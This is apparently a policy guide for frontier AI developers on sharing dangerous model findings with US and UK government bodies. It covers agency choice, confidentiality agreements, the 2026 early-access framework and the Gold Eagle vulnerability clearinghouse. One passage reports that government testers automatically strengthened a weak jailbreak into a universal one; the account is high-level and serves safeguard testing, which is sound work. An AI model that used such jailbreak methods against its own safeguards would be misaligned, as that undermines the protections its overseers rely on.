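Several other points are also unknown, and a developer should ask about them before sending anything:

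- Do all the agencies in a joint test receive the developer's documents, or only the results?
- Who approves a request from another agency, and will the developer hear about it?
- Can White House staff see raw results as well as summaries?
- May the NSA or Cyber Command use the finding in their own operations?
- Will an allied government receive it, and under whose rules?

If an official cannot answer some of these questions, the developer can hold back the most dangerous details until someone with the authority to answer them does.

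### Testing the candidates

No US body fully meets the four tests that Kolt and colleagues set for a government recipient: security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence.

The NSA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories have the strongest security, since they guard secrets every day, although the NSA has had serious leaks. Much less is publicly known about how CAISI protects the ordinary company documents it keeps. A health agency accustomed to open research may need help before it can safely store a dangerous biological result.

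Which agency is most competent depends on the subject of the finding. CAISI has the broadest experience of testing commercial models, but the NSA and the Energy Department know far more about their own fields. Assessing a finding can take both kinds of expertise, because a weapons scientist may not realise that a model's answer depended on an unusual prompt, and a model tester may not notice a mistake that makes the answer unworkable.

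CAISI can do little alone because it can neither order anyone to fix a system nor stop a release. The NSA can do more, and CISA can require civilian agencies to act. But a finding may need a response from outside government, such as a patch from a software company. In that case, the best recipient is the agency that can quickly find the right engineer.

The present arrangements are weakest on independence. CAISI was designed as a technical body, but its staff's informal links to the White House make it harder to be confident that politics will not affect its work. The task force answers directly to the president. The NSA has an interest in using the same weaknesses that it helps others repair. A developer can still use any of these bodies, but should hesitate to give one of them the only copy of a finding that its leaders might prefer to suppress or exploit.

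### One front door or several

A developer has good reason to send all its findings to one recipient. It can negotiate one agreement, train its staff in one procedure and get to know one set of officials. It does not have to decide in a hurry whether a strange result should go to the NSA or the Energy Department. A single recipient can also notice patterns, such as three companies finding the same ability in their models in the same month. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer values having such a contact.

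A central office also has practical drawbacks. If it stored every finding, it would be an attractive target for spies. It also delays reports, since its staff have to understand each one before passing it on. If the office loses its director or its political backing, the whole channel suffers, and CAISI had both problems in 2026. Those problems strengthen the case Kolt and colleagues make for specialist recipients.

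Specialist channels also have drawbacks, because the developer must maintain several contacts and two agencies may each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. A reasonable compromise is to register findings with CAISI and send the dangerous details to specialists. CAISI would learn that a report exists, how serious it is and who has it, without needing a copy of the attack code or the training recipe. It could then bring in other agencies, and a thief who broke into its files would get much less. A developer should also have a named contact at a second agency in case CAISI does not respond.

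### Recipients for the worked case

The developer should send Document A, the test scores, to CAISI, which can compare them with results from other companies. It should also tell the NSA, because the scores show a large jump in hacking ability. Telling the NSA may start the process of deciding whether the model is a covered frontier model, so the developer should settle its release plans first. Keeping the scores from the NSA would gain the developer little, because the agency can test the model once it is on the market, whether or not the developer cooperates.

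Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, should go to the firms that make the affected software, with Gold Eagle as the main government recipient. If a flaw threatens a hospital or a power station, the developer should also alert CISA. Avoiding the NSA may not keep the list from that agency, because the order made it one of the Treasury's advisers in forming the clearinghouse. Telling the software firms at the same time is a better safeguard, because once they start work on patches, no agency can keep the flaws secret for its own use for very long.

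Document C, the training method, should have the fewest readers. At first, CAISI and the NSA need only the general warning about it. If officials later need the method itself, one or two cleared specialists at the NSA could read it at the company's offices and leave without a copy. CAISI would know about the meeting. The developer should not circulate the method through the TRAINS Taskforce, since most of its members don't need it for any decision. The developer also should not send it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which may need to know what a model can do before it decides on export controls but would rarely need the method.

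## Signing an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A developer that plans to use CAISI as its main contact should sign an agreement with it before sending anything. Five frontier developers have such agreements. The full texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders know them mainly through NIST's announcements.

### The 2024 memoranda

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda describe how two parties intend to work together and usually have no legal force. According to NIST, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. Early access gives a company the chance to fix problems before the public has the model, and testers can use the later access to examine the version that people use.

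The memoranda also provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and assessing and reducing their risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to each company. The trade news site FedScoop noted at the time that this went further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, because government staff could examine the models themselves.

Anthropic has described some of the feedback it received from the US and British testers. They built a system that automatically improves attacks on a model's safeguards, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic is using the result to strengthen its safeguards. Here the sensitive finding went from the government to the company, so an agreement needs to protect information that either side shares.

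### The renegotiation and the May 2026 agreements

By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) and MeriTalk, these were with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST attributed the changes to the commerce secretary's instructions and to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy, but did not say which terms had changed.

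NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation. NIST described the new agreements differently from the 2024 memoranda.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memorandum of understanding | "Agreements", with no form given |
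| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release and assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards |
| Research | Measuring abilities and risks, and reducing the risks | Measuring abilities and improving AI security |
| Testers | The institute | CAISI, with evaluators from across government |
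| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| UK involvement | Close collaboration on feedback to companies | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | Safer development and use of AI | Voluntary product improvements, and government understanding of AI abilities and international competition |

The reference to international competition matters for confidentiality because test scores that a company supplies to help find dangerous behaviour could also help officials judge how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones. Trade and intelligence officials might then want to see the scores.

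The missing reference to Britain does not mean much. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out in a letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI and UK AISI had jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July.

It is also unclear how much of the testing is classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which leaves room for unclassified tests as well.

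NIST added that it had drafted the agreements flexibly so that they could keep up with advances in AI. Flexible wording saves the parties from renegotiating whenever they want a new test. It may also allow uses of a company's material that the company did not foresee when it signed.

### How much of the text is public

Less official information about the agreements is available now than in early May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the new agreements from its site. The old link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's own website. The removal does not mean the agreements ended. In August, Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify it.

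The surviving copies of the 2024 and 2026 announcements don't quote any clauses from the agreements. They also omit how long the agreements last, what counts as confidential and what happens after a leak. It is unclear whether the agreements became legally binding when the centre renegotiated them.

A request under US FOIA might reveal more. The Intercept (2026) sued under that law and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those contracts differ in kind from CAISI's testing agreements, but the case shows that outsiders can sometimes get at least part of an AI company's paperwork with the government.

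Another lawsuit is less likely to uncover CAISI's terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four bodies in September 2026 for records about the early-access framework and Gold Eagle. El-Mallawany (2026) told the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that none of the four had produced any records by 1 September. The group had sent its Commerce Department request to the Bureau of Industry and Security, not NIST, and had not asked for CAISI's agreements, so it could win the case without obtaining them.

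Securities filings are another possible source. Listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, must file their most important contracts with the US securities regulator, but a testing agreement would probably have to be filed only if a large part of the company's business depended on it.

A developer should draft its agreement assuming that the public may one day read parts of it. It can put sensitive details, such as the name of an unreleased model or a description of a planned test, in a separate annex. Officials can then more easily release the ordinary terms without exposing those details.

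### Memorandum, nondisclosure agreement or CRADA

A developer can choose among three main legal forms, and it can combine them.

| Form | Purpose | What it binds the government to | Public examples at CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Sets out how the parties plan to work together | Usually nothing that a court would enforce | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Protects secrets | Keeping defined material secret and using it only as agreed | None known |
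| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Governs joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner | The agreed research terms, and confidentiality rules set by statute | Scale AI and OpenMined |

A memorandum is quick to negotiate because neither side commits to much. It can include a promise of confidentiality, but a company would probably have no legal remedy if officials broke it. However, a document called a memorandum can still be a contract if both sides make firm promises in it. The 2024 memoranda may therefore be more binding than their name suggests, but an outsider would have to read them to know.

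A nondisclosure agreement is a contract, so it offers firmer protection, but it does not oblige the government to test anything or give feedback. The developer should check that the person signing for the government has the authority to make contracts, since an evaluator's promise may not bind the agency. Even a valid agreement cannot override the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits a longer research project. The federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay its partner. The agreement also settles who owns any inventions, and the government normally keeps the right to use them for its own purposes. Those terms matter if a developer expects to invent a new safeguard with CAISI's staff. For a company with trade secrets, the main attraction is that a statute provides part of a CRADA's confidentiality,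 so protection doesn't depend only on what the parties negotiate.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one example, the CRADA that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced with the centre in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and Scale wrote 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm. Scale published the resulting test, DualChem, 20 months after announcing the partnership, a reasonable pace for research but far too slow for an urgent warning.

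Most developers should sign at least a nondisclosure agreement before sharing anything that would hurt them if it leaked. The parties can also sign a memorandum to set out the wider relationship, and add a CRADA if they decide to do research together.

### The clauses to settle

Eight clauses deserve most of the negotiating time. The public record contains very little about how the existing agreements treat them.

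| Clause | What the developer should ask for | Public evidence about existing agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential material | Protection for documents it marks, and for transcripts, scores and discoveries from testing | None |
| Permitted uses | A list of purposes, with notice before any other use | NIST has given only broad purposes |
| Onward sharing | A list of recipients, with its consent for any addition | Other agencies' evaluators may take part; no rules for passing on documents |
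| Storage and deletion | Few copies, a named place for each, and a date for its return or destruction | None |
| Publication | Time to remove secrets from a draft | No terms, though partners have published some joint work |
| Staff access | A current list of names and recent employers | No terms |
| Exit | The right to leave at short notice, with confidentiality continuing | No terms; the 2024 agreements did change through renegotiation |
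| Remedy for breach | Rapid notice, the right to suspend access, and damages where the contract is binding | None |

The definition of confidential material needs to cover what officials discover as well as what they receive. For example, while CAISI is testing a model without safeguards, the model might find a new flaw in another firm's software. A definition limited to the developer's own documents would not cover that flaw. The agreement should also state who will warn the software maker and how soon. But a developer should not mark everything confidential, because officials would then struggle to tell a routine score from one that indicates danger.

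CAISI will also need to keep test questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that a trustworthy test must use questions that are new to the models, because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. If CAISI runs its questions through a developer's servers, the developer may log them. Officials will reasonably want the company to promise to delete those logs and not to train on the questions.

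Limits on how the government uses test results will be harder to get. The Commerce Department also runs export controls, and it is unlikely to promise to ignore an alarming result when deciding who may receive a model. A developer has a better chance of getting the right to see the result and respond before officials use it in a decision about the company.

An agreement with NIST may not bind evaluators from other agencies, such as the Energy Department or the NSA, so each agency that takes part should sign the agreement or accept its terms in writing. The same applies to foreign partners. The US and UK institutes had a memorandum with each other by 2024, but an understanding between two governments does not necessarily give a company any rights.

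Developers can reduce the storage problem by making fewer copies. In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes their research into how to test AI systems while keeping the data, model or test questions confidential. Such software can let an evaluator send a test to where the owner keeps the data and get back only the result.

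That approach may not work for classified tests, because officials generally cannot put classified questions on a company's ordinary computers. They might need a copy of the model inside a government system. The agreement should then specify where the copy will be, who can use it and when officials must destroy it. Federal law requires agencies to keep many of their records, so CAISI may have to keep its report about the model even if it can delete the copy.

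The developer should ask where evaluators used to work. Collin Burns, the director whom the government dismissed in April 2026, had worked for Anthropic. There is no suggestion that Burns misused any information, but the head of the centre could see secrets from several competitors. CAISI needs people with experience at AI companies, so its tests would be worse if developers refused to deal with them. A developer can instead ask that anyone who recently worked for a rival, or is about to join one, not see its most sensitive documents.

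Publication is harder to negotiate because the public has an interest in it too. A developer needs time to check a draft for trade secrets, but a veto over the conclusions would let it suppress a bad result, and readers would then have less reason to trust the good ones. El-Mallawany cites an August 2026 essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she identifies as CAISI's founding director, argues that the value of trusted, independent testing standards outweighs any risk of disclosure. That argument is strong for test methods and overall scores, but much weaker for a working attack or a training recipe.

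Recent practice reveals little about the existing publication terms. Anthropic published its account of the jailbreak work, and Scale released DualChem in October 2026 with findings from about 30 models. Since the centre has paused its own public reports, a developer that wants its results made public should secure the right to publish them itself.

The exit clause has to allow for further upheaval at the centre. A developer should name NIST or the Commerce Department as the other party and settle what happens to its material if the centre closes or moves. Confidentiality should continue after either side withdraws from the agreement.

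If officials break a binding contract, the developer may be able to seek damages in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government. However, a leaked training method would be hard to value, and no payment would make it secret again. Fast notice is more useful because a developer that hears about a leak within a day can still close off access to its systems or warn a software maker. It can also stop sending material, which may be its only practical remedy under a non-binding memorandum.

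### Agreements for the worked case

The developer should put Document A, the test scores, under a nondisclosure agreement with NIST. The agreement should also cover anything CAISI learns by testing the model. Because the NSA will receive the scores too, it should sign the same agreement or a matching one. The developer could ask for two weeks to check any draft report for trade secrets.

CAISI does not need a copy of Document B, the list of unpatched flaws. But the nondisclosure agreement needs an exception that lets either side tell a software maker about an unpatched flaw in its product immediately, without asking the other for permission.

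CAISI needs only a general warning about the training method (Document C), and the nondisclosure agreement can cover that warning. Signed terms should be in place before any NSA specialists come to the company's offices to read the method. If the developer later wants to study the method with CAISI's researchers, it should first negotiate a CRADA that settles who will own any resulting inventions.

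## Using the 2026 US early-access framework and vulnerability clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 led to two channels in addition to CAISI's agreements: an early-access framework for unreleased models with strong hacking abilities, and Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Both are formally voluntary. The administration has published the order but not the detailed rules of either channel, so a developer has to base its plans on the order's wording and other companies' experience.

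### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the framework. They had to start with a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

Cyber ability is a sensible starting point. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains that testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a flaw, while experts disagree much more about how to tell whether a model could help build a biological weapon. But a model with alarming biological abilities and only ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the framework.

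The threshold is secret, so a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model passes. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that most laboratory staff have no security clearance. The few who do may be unable to explain the reasons for an assessment to the engineers who have to act on it.

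A developer can ask for the NSA director's decision while it is still developing the model, which gives the developer time to adjust its release plans. The order sets no deadline for the decision.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when those partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

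An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. According to Just Security, President Trump withdrew it hours before a signing ceremony in May because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. A shorter review is easier to fit into a commercial schedule, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that it might not be long enough to identify the risks.

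The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, aiming to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or power company could use the model to find its own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements. A developer should propose its own list early and give a reason for each name, because each added partner increases the risk that the model will leak.

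The order also calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but someone still has to write the actual terms into an agreement. Under another clause in the Federal Register text, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked could not sue based on the order alone, so it still needs signed agreements.

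The developer should state in the agreement that early access is for evaluation only and that any operational use needs a separate contract. This limit is especially important because, three days after signing the order, the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming, so the developer should specify in the agreement which of these subjects are off limits.

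Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence, permit or advance clearance before a company develops or releases a model.

### What is known of the finished framework

The administration finished the framework around the deadline of 1 August 2026. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House met technology companies on 4 August to discuss it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and remains unpublished now. A nonprofit is suing for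 the records.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in early August that the plan would exempt cheaper open models, which other people can download and run themselves. The exemption would spare small developers a process they might struggle to afford. It could also leave a gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

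The secrecy favors large companies that have read the rules, because they can design their tests and release schedules around them, while newcomers have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. The government has good reason to keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret, since developers could train models to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to procedural rules, such as how to apply and how long officials have to reply.

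A developer without a copy of the framework should ask ONCD or the NSA for one before offering a model. If officials will show it only to cleared staff, the developer can still ask for an unclassified letter setting out the dates, agencies involved and confidentiality terms.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it was released about five weeks before the framework was ready. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

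According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. By then the limited stage had lasted 12 days. That is short for a safety review, but a delay of that length hurts a company in close competition, and OpenAI did not know at the start how long it would last. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

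Accounts of how OpenAI chose its partners differ. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted the partners. If RANE is right, officials could veto a customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that the partners seemed to be a small set of US companies, so a developer's important customers abroad may be unable to take part in the first stage.

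Much less is public about releases since August, apart from VandeHei's report of rejected models. No developer appears to have published a step-by-step account of taking a named model through the finished framework, so GPT-5.6 is still the best guide to timing, though not a very reliable one.

### How Gold Eagle handles a software flaw

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, and the White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the agencies behind it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it sits within the Treasury, with support from the other agencies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration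 had not specified who would oversee it day to day. CISA has since said it helps run the clearinghouse.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University does much of the technical work. Its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped people report software flaws since 1988, and since 2020 has used an online platform called VINCE to do so. On VINCE, the person who found a flaw can discuss it with the software's maker and a neutral coordinator. CISA used VINCE for its own disclosure programme before Gold Eagle existed.

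A report goes through roughly these stages:

1. **Intake.** A developer or other participant submits a flaw that it found with AI.
2. **Removal of duplicates.** Several models may find the same flaw in a popular piece of software. Gold Eagle combines the reports so that the maker doesn't have to read each one.
3. **Validation.** The clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real.
4. **Triage.** Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent.
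5. **Handover.** If a report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case on the disclosure platform, where coordinators bring in the software's maker.
6. **Repair.** The maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps to get it to the organisations that need it most.

Early accounts differed on where a report enters the system. At the launch, officials described VINCE as the entry point, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could use it to report a flaw to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) instead describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) summarises CISA's August announcement, which fits the K&L Gates description better and is probably the more reliable source.

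According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA planned to open VINCE-NT, a successor to the disclosure platform, on 17 September and to require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November. People can still use the old portal to reach CERT/CC, but a developer that wants CISA to act should now use VINCE-NT.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and it leaves the existing channels in place. In guidance quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA tells people to keep using the disclosure platform for traditional vulnerability reports. A company under attack should still file an incident report through the usual channels. Software makers' own disclosure programmes continue, as do industry projects such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena, which coordinate the response to flaws in open-source software.

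### Whether it is worth using

Experts disagree about how much the clearinghouse adds. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach overworked software maintainers.

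The clearinghouse's checking of reported flaws is probably its least useful service to a frontier developer, because the best models have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The government's main advantage is in getting patches installed. It knows which flaws hostile states are likely to exploit, and it can advise a water company that cannot simply switch off its equipment to install an update. Speed matters because attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security firm Mandiant said that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches came out.

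Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months. Moving CISA's cases to VINCE-NT may shift that burden to CISA, which is short of staff too. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

A database of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris asked why hackers would attack a thousand software projects separately if they could find all the flaws in one place. At the launch, a White House official said Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to distribute details of the flaws without leaks. The Treasury's security has also come into question. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes a congressional hearing that followed a breach of a Treasury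 system. There is no public sign that the breach affected Gold Eagle.

### Public terms of participation

By late July the government had published no confidentiality rules for submissions, according to K&L Gates. The terms were still unclear in early September, when *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggested that a contract for participants might eventually provide some protection. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists many of the open questions, and later accounts answer only a few.

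| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Must a company report flaws? | No |
| Who can join? | Organisations can apply by email. There is no full list of participants |
| Can a reporter stay anonymous? | Yes on VINCE, but only people who give contact details can join the discussions |
| How long do flaws stay within the group? | No published period |
| May a software maker warn its customers? | No published rule |
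| Must the maker write a patch, or operators install it? | Gold Eagle has no power to order either, and no commitments are public |
| Can regulators use a report against the company? | No published programme rule, though the 2015 Act may protect some reports |

Known participants include WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. Its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) told members how to apply. Anthropic has also said it will take part. In early August, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* still described the system as closed to the public.

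The lack of clear terms could discourage companies from taking part. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet because they do not know whether doing so will expose them to legal trouble. An AI developer that reports a flaw in someone else's product has less to fear from regulators than the product's maker does, but it could still face a complaint from the maker if the government leaked the flaw.

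The Software Engineering Institute's legal status offers some reassurance because, as a federally funded research centre, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. But K&L Gates points out that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which here is the Defense Department. A developer should ask whether that duty extends to individual reports. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that VINCE posts flaws and suggested fixes publicly. Publication normally comes after the software's maker has had time to write a patch, but the developer should get a date in writing.

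### Is early access really voluntary?

The administration says participation is voluntary. Section 3 rules out mandatory licensing, and the White House says it opposes regulating AI.

Critics reply that refusing has become too risky. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, argued that the order really set up an involuntary approval system, and saw the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. By its account, OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, then waited for permission to release it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, also read the delay as evidence that the treatment of Anthropic was becoming a general policy.

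The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It argues that without public rules, officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

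Just Security has published the opposite complaint, that the order is too weak because a voluntary system cannot control a reckless developer or one that later stops cooperating. Both criticisms can be right, since a large American company with government contracts and an export business has a lot to lose by refusing, while a small or foreign developer may have very little to lose.

The law partly explains why the pressure is informal. Another Just Security article argues that the president could not have created a compulsory permit system without statutory authority, existing or new, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. Export controls already have a legal basis, so the Commerce Department can restrict a particular model without claiming a general power to license AI. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a series of interventions in individual companies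 without clear rules.

On balance, the framework is voluntary in law but hard for a leading US developer to refuse in practice. The public evidence comes mainly from two companies in one month, before the framework was complete, so it is too early to say how officials would treat an outright refusal. A developer that takes part should record in writing that its participation is voluntary and that it has not agreed to wait for approval. This may not prevent pressure, but it would make it harder for officials to claim later that the developer had accepted a licensing system.

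### Routes for documents A and B

The developer should share Document A, the test scores of the unreleased model, through the early-access framework. It should send the scores to the NSA while the release date is still flexible, and ask the NSA to decide whether the model is covered. For instance, if it wants trusted partners to have the model on 1 March, it should be ready to give the government access by 30 January and should ask for the NSA's decision well before then. If the partner stage lasted as long as it did for GPT-5.6, public release would follow around 13 March, but the developer should not promise customers that date.

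Besides seeing the scores, officials will want to run the model, ideally on the developer's own servers. Before access begins, the developer should have signed terms and an agreed list of partners.

Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, belongs in the disclosure system. The developer should report the flaws to the software makers and send Gold Eagle only those that need national coordination, such as a flaw in software that hospitals and power companies share, one that affects many products, or one in software whose maker does not reply. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse mainly for such cases, and not as the first place to report every flaw. A minor flaw doesn't need to go into a government database if the software's maker is responsive.

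If the developer has not joined Gold Eagle, it can submit these reports to CISA through VINCE-NT. It should give its contact details so that it can help the maker reproduce the flaw, but it doesn't need to name the unreleased model, because the maker only needs to know how the flaw works.

Trusted partners may find the same flaws as the developer once they have the model, and attackers may find them after public release. The developer should therefore report the flaws as soon as it confirms them, without waiting for the NSA's decision, and should not release the model widely until the makers of the most important software have had time to issue patches.

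## Sharing findings with the UK AI Security Institute

Several developers that share findings with CAISI also share them with its British counterpart, UK AISI. The technical work is similar, but the laws differ, so a developer needs separate terms for each country.

### What the institute is in law

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity, so a developer that wants a binding agreement makes it with a minister or official acting for the Crown, as the British state is known in law. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* placed it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Agreements that name DSIT probably still hold, because the Crown remains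 the other party, but a developer should ask for written confirmation of who now looks after its documents.

The Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's adoption of AI, so a developer may want the same kind of barrier between testing and purchasing that it would ask CAISI for.

No statute gives UK AISI power over developers. In *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, Hersey (2024) reported that the government had promised legislation to underpin the institute's powers. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also found no general duty on developers to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

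Developers can therefore refuse. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described one apparent refusal, which Anthropic had not publicly explained. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with the company.

That may change under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government proposed an amendment on AI in October 2026. Smith (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test models and penalise those that refused. On this reading, a developer could fall under the law simply because a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the milder aim of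 learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. The details would come in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

The bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), it returns to the House of Lords on 7 December. It would also make regulated organisations report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. It is unclear what role UK AISI would have in using any new powers.

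Legal powers would make access more dependable, but they could also make companies more guarded. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, outside British jurisdiction. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

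### The memorandum with Google DeepMind

The most detailed public agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December 2025. Much of it concerns schools, public services and scientific research. One section covers security, and in it Google DeepMind undertakes to do three things with UK AISI:

- exchange more technical information about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks;
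- give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models;
- carry out joint research on safety, security and society's resilience to AI.

The memorandum covers a wide range of information. Signs of accelerating progress, for example, could include how much of a company's research its own models now do, which competitors would want to know. The promise of priority access is vaguer, because the memorandum does not define "priority" or specify how long before release access must begin or whether testers get a version without safeguards.

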